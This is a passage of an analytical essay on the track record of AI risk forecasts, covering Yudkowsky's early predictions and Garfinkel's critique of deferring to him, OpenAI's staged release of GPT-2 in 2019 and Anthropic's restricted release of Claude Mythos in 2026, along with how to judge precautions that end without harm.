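None of these dates for the Singularity was a warning. Yudkowsky wanted it to happen, and hoped to cause it. But he did give one dated warning of catastrophe, and it is the closest thing in his record to the warnings people give now. In early 1999, in a message quoted in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. The danger was war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He expected that war before 2015 and thought it could come as early as 2003. AI was supposed to be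 the rescue, so he argued for building it quickly and was not "picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept. (Truthdig runs two dates together here: 2010 was his guess for the arrival of the technology, not for the end of the world.)

When a subscriber told him that the discussion sounded as out of touch as Scientology, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that there was obviously a 1% chance of Earth being destroyed, and asked why it couldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. This is a bad argument because, although it shows that a catastrophe is possible, it gives no reason to prefer one of those numbers to another.

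### From building AI to warning about it

In 2000 the institute answered "Yes" on its website to the question of whether smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humanity, at least for its own design. The next year Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something designers would have to produce, and warned that an AI's psychology might differ greatly from a human's. He later said the main fault in his early plans was that they had not allowed for how hard and how important this problem was. He dates his worst mistakes to before 2003. But he didn't immediately give up on building AI, and in 2005 he was still describing the brilliant programmers his small team would need.

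On his website, he now tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. This includes every statement in the table. By May 2006 a correspondent knew him as "very skeptical of future predictions", and Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was in too bad a state for him to repair.

### Garfinkel's case against deference

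Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the most careful use of this history in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best do so "with dignity". Garfinkel worried that newcomers would adopt this view because of who held it. He also thought that claiming near-certain doom without strong reasons leads some people to dismiss the whole concern, which is a form of the credibility argument.

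Two of his six examples were predictions that had plainly failed: the nanotechnology warning and the expectation that the institute's small team could build AGI by about 2010. The institute had sponsored a new programming language for this purpose, called Flare, whose promoters expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

Three more of Garfinkel's examples were positions he considered overconfident, although events hadn't settled them. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself and set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had serious gaps. He also relied on "coherence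 arguments", which draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave from theorems about consistent choice. The last example was that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and showed that he tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel therefore argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

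Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the post itself. He later explained that he had used the cases that came to mind. Some years before, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away with the impression that a dramatic and confident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. Examples chosen this way can show that Yudkowsky made some very bad predictions, but not how often he made them. Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference, and that on reflection he might drop the example about coherence.

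### Youth, originality and better forecasts

One reader protested that citing the views of a barely 20-year-old was like digging up somebody's high-school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few people that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade or so, help found an organization in response, and give it years of their lives. Garfinkel's argument is the stronger one. Youth is a reasonable excuse for what Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, but by October 2001 he was 22 and a research fellow writing about his own field. Yudkowsky had given 2005 to 2020 as his 90% range, which the same reader thought sounded more like a 70% range.

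Yudkowsky responded in a 2021 essay written as a series of imaginary conversations. He mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" for the 1999 dates, but said in his defense that almost nobody at the time put probability distributions on forecasts. Yet he already knew that method, though he used it badly. The 1999 message gave the 30% chance of survival, and *The Plan to Singularity* said that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". His stronger point was that the young man had at least been plainly wrong, in a way he could notice, instead of hiding behind a very wide range of dates.

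Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel was judging him by the wrong measure. Ngo argued that people who do pioneering work will have mixed records, and that others should look to them for ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. He thought Yudkowsky had done very well by that measure, since many researchers moved toward his view of AI risk over the following decade.

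Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), answered that funders do need the probabilities. Work to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity, for example, matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. A *New York Times* reporter recalled Yudkowsky putting the chance that AI kills everyone at 99.5%, which would mean the pandemic work makes a difference in one future in 200. At 5%, near Garfinkel's own estimate, it would make a difference in 190 of the 200. In reply, Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his general outlook a share of the resources. That seems sensible, but it means abandoning the 99.5% estimate.

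Some of Yudkowsky's later forecasts went better. Before 2022 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a modest win for Yudkowsky, since both men had thought it unlikely, but here he underestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas in 2001 he had overestimated it.

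### Why he stopped naming dates

The 2021 essay mainly attacked methods of predicting when AGI would arrive. In its first conversation, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec explains his forecast of strong AI around 2010. Moravec had estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and had extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when supercomputers would match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, almost exactly on schedule, but AGI did not follow.

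Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three things, and Moravec had a graph of only one. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time *t* when

*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

where *C* is the computing power available, *K* is what researchers know about building minds, and *R* is how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Better knowledge lowers *R*. Nobody could plot *K*, and almost nobody knew anything about *R*, so an accurate graph of *C* couldn't produce a date.

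Yudkowsky's early dates came partly from the same kind of calculation. In an e-mail of January 18, 2001, he mentioned an old estimate that human equivalence would take 10¹⁷ operations per second and would arrive in 2025. The day before, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he had explained why his date was now so much earlier. He had decided that the brain needs its parallel power mainly to make up for slow neurons, so he had cut the requirement by three or four orders of magnitude. That leaves 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly Moravec's figure, and a date within two years of Moravec's. He also believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. When another subscriber asked where the plans were, he replied that he had not claimed to have written them down, only that he thought he knew how to do it.

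His argument is convincing against anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive from computing power alone. It is weaker against forecasts like Kokotajlo's, which extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, because that trend already reflects gains in knowledge as well as hardware. But a forecaster still has to guess how long those tasks must be for a system to count as AGI.

In the same essay Yudkowsky called naming particular years "cognitively harmful", although he admitted that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. In 2017, however, he took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim with no year. In a profile carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, Yudkowsky said all he now wanted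 was that the world turn back from superintelligent AI "and we get to not die in the immediate future".

Critics object that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, because each year without a catastrophe is compatible with it. Defenders answer that such a warning can still be correct. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who reasonably worries about an eventual pandemic without forecasting one for November 2019. He also pointed out that people had thought powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away, so waiting until the date is clear could mean waiting too long.

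The defenders are right that the claim in the book's title can be true. But the only direct way to refute it is to build superintelligence and survive, so critics have to test the reasoning behind it instead. Parts of that reasoning can be tested sooner. So far the evidence is against the idea of a small team building advanced AI in a basement, because the leading systems have come from companies with enormous computing power and data.

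Yudkowsky's record counts against other people's forecasts only to the extent that they relied on him. Hinton and Hassabis make their own forecasts, and would presumably have made the same ones without him. Garfinkel was worried about "deference cascades", in which people adopt Yudkowsky's view and others then adopt it from them. If ten people say 90% and nine of them got the number from the tenth, there is only one estimate, and any reason to doubt the tenth person's judgment applies to all ten. This may have been a serious problem among the close-knit futurists of the 1990s, who supplied many of the old forecasts in the collections. It is a much smaller problem for a forecaster who publishes a model that others can check. Garfinkel himself gave Yudkowsky's confidence little weight and put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage,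 but still thought it might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

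## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Simon, Minsky and Yudkowsky all said roughly when they expected machines to match or surpass people. OpenAI gave no date for AGI when it announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It warned about fake text and withheld the full model because people might misuse it.

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

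OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It therefore published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

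The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, its May update, or the August and November release posts. It seems to have come from headlines and critics. The April 2026 Decoder article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts the phrase in quotation marks and attributes it to OpenAI, and Gary Marcus uses it as if it were the announcement's title. The paraphrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision.

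### Nine months of releases

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects between steps. It also shared the unreleased versions with selected research partners. One of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible they found the output of the three largest versions.

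| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Other people were soon building their own versions of GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that renting the chips to train a copy would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The previous model had needed eight graphics chips for a month, so Howard calculated that one ten times larger would need about 80. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

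By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. That month *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had built an open-source version of GPT-2. The delay kept the technology from the general public for about half a year, and from well-funded groups for less time. Larger models were already public by November, when OpenAI released the last version partly to complete its test of staged release.

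OpenAI gave the credibility scores as one reason for going ahead with the release. Doubling the model from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters had raised the score by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase in size. Comparing a new version with the last one is sensible, because a release should be judged by the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 human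 posts. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be fake. If both error rates were 0.1%, the figure would be 91%. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy on the order of 99.9%.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no instances of it, and it conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat. These findings concerned the smaller versions, because the full model had only just become public.

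### Publicity, closed science and the case for delay

Academics who worked on language were mostly hostile. Howard said they complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret only to attract attention. He agreed that it was mainly a scaled-up version of something the same team had published months earlier. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and he thought showing what is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology.

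The charge of publicity seeking was easy to believe because OpenAI, despite its name, had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while withholding it from most researchers. Cohen raised a more practical objection in *MIT Technology Review*'s *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that language models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated, so withholding GPT-2 slowed the defenders more than those trying to copy it. OpenAI had partly answered this in May by publishing large samples of output from all four versions. Researchers could train detectors on those samples, but they couldn't test what a determined opponent might do with the model itself.

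Oren Etzioni, whose institute copied OpenAI's staged approach for its model Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for the delayed release to be useful, except as a precedent for later projects.

The best argument for delay came from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in software normally tells the people who can fix it before publishing the details. If attackers learn of the flaw first, it is called a "zero-day", because the defenders have had no days to prepare. Howard was reluctant to make zero-day threats acceptable in AI. But he expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford its own copy of the model. He also thought that ordinary people needed the same tools to defend themselves.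 He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

The analogy to software is limited because a delay there gives developers time to write a patch. No patch could make the public less willing to believe a fake article, and the detectors still weren't good enough after nine months of work. GPT-2's delay was useful mainly for discussion.

### Clark, OpenAI and Brundage look back

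Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the people who signed the announcement. In 2024 he reviewed the list of misuses in *Import AI 375*. He found that all of them had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and that they had been less significant than he expected. He thought OpenAI had missed perhaps the most disruptive use, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. After two years of selling access to later models, OpenAI similarly reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

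Clark thought the mistake came from imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Few organizations have that much skill, and large-scale misuse required interfaces that anyone could use, which came later. He also regretted that OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, so outsiders had little reason to trust its warning about impersonation. He concluded more generally that people in his position can foresee the kinds of harm but have a poor record of predicting their timing, extent, and severity.

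Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by provoking people to build and release their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. Of his three examples, Grover is a weak one, since its developers also initially held back their larger versions, and Cohen's copy is a better one. Either way, withholding the model was never going to stop others from building one for long, because training costs fell quickly. Clark roughly estimated that a model that cost $50,000 to train in 2019 cost $250 five years later.

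OpenAI's account changed in 2025, when its *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which it could prepare for only by practicing on weaker systems. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release models and learn from how people used them.

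Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release before leaving OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that OpenAI had released the model in steps, shared what it learned at each one, and been thanked by many security experts. He said none of this depended on AGI arriving suddenly. He feared that OpenAI's new account would create a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

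The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In the announcement, OpenAI discussed misuse by people and publication rules in biotechnology and cybersecurity, but did not mention a leap to AGI. However, the February plan did not include the steps, and OpenAI's later account has some basis. In August 2019 Clark told *MIT Technology Review* that people building AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. So the release was partly practice for AGI. Such practice makes sense whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually, so this doesn't show that the caution rested on a mistaken theory.

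### Claude Mythos in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave the model to a small group of organizations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair the flaws first. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

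Commentators immediately compared Claude Mythos with GPT-2, partly because Dario Amodei, who now ran Anthropic, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019. The Economist's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) noted that models far more powerful than GPT-2 had since appeared "without unleashing Armageddon", but added that Amodei might be right this time. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted on a general precautionary principle because it didn't know what it had, which was reasonable even though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The decision about Mythos, by contrast, was "not about an amorphous fear".

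The evidence for Mythos was of a different kind. According to The Decoder, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. These results were close to the experimental support for a specific misuse that Clark had found missing in 2019. The zero-day analogy also fits Mythos much better than GPT-2, because software companies could use the delay to write patches.

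Mowshowitz admitted he was taking Anthropic's word for much of this. The Economist noted that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are uniquely powerful, and that it would eventually charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor. But Google, a direct competitor, joined the program, and the maintainers of open-source software can check whether a reported flaw exists.

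On June 9, Anthropic released two successor models, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model.

Marcus saw the release as proof of a routine. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that the world hadn't ended and that three people who had signed the GPT-2 announcement were still doing the same thing seven years later: "Scare, hype, release." He had been less dismissive in April, when he wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that he couldn't tell how serious the situation was but that time to prepare was running out.

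Marcus is right about the incentive. Just over a week before releasing Fable, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and it charged twice as much for Fable as for its next best model. But the release doesn't show that the April warning was false. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and Fable came with safeguards. The speed of the release is a better reason for suspicion. Anthropic had written before the release that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had, and Fable appeared only nine weeks after the April announcement.

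Later events support the claim about ability more clearly than the claim about danger. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the number of software flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck, the security company that keeps the count, said AI was driving most of what it was seeing. Attackers were also moving faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and its use in an attack falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that most urgently needed repair had hardly grown. Several large American computer systems failed in November, but no company or agency blamed an attack, and most of the failures happened during changes or repairs. None of this shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released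 Mythos to everyone in April.

### Can a precaution be a false alarm?

The lack of harm doesn't contradict OpenAI, which had said only that harm was possible. But taking a precaution also means judging that the danger is likely and serious enough to outweigh the drawbacks, and that judgment can be wrong.

Let *p* be the chance that immediate release causes a serious harm that a delay would prevent, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of the delay. Delay is worthwhile when

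*p* × *H* > *C*

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as the delay, a developer should wait whenever *p* is above 2%. If *p* is 5%, immediate release would turn out fine 19 times out of 20, but waiting would still be the right decision every time. This is why Brundage objected to requiring overwhelming evidence of danger, which would mean waiting only when *p* is close to 100%, however large the harm.

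One harmless model is therefore weak evidence against the people who were cautious about it, but a long series of harmless models would be much stronger evidence. If developers withheld 60 models, estimating that each had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and all 60 proved harmless on release, it would be reasonable to conclude that the estimate was too high, because the odds of such a run would be only about one in 20 if it were correct. Critics who compare GPT-2 with Mythos have two cases, and the Mythos case is unresolved.

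A further difficulty is that a successful precaution also ends with no harm. If software companies repair the flaws that Mythos finds, the lack of attacks on those flaws is what Anthropic was hoping for. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released all of it, without a reliable detector or any other strong defense in place, and serious misuse came only with later models. That is fairly good evidence that *p* was low for GPT-2 from the start. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have known this in February 2019, when nobody had seen a model write so well. The downside of its caution was also modest, since researchers who couldn't afford to train a copy waited up to nine months for the full model.

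Whether the public hears a precaution as a prediction also affects the credibility argument. Many people remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI declared too dangerous to release and then released without incident, so they see it as a false alarm regardless of what OpenAI wrote. The Economist remembered it that way in 2026 but still took the new warning seriously because of the evidence that came with it.

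Because a precaution is hard to refute, a company could withhold any product it likes and claim credit when nothing goes wrong. It can guard against suspicion of this by saying in advance what would change its mind. OpenAI did so in August 2019, when it said it planned to publish the full model in a few months unless research by its partners, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, gave it reason not to. Anthropic's condition was working safeguards, which outsiders can test by trying to get past them.
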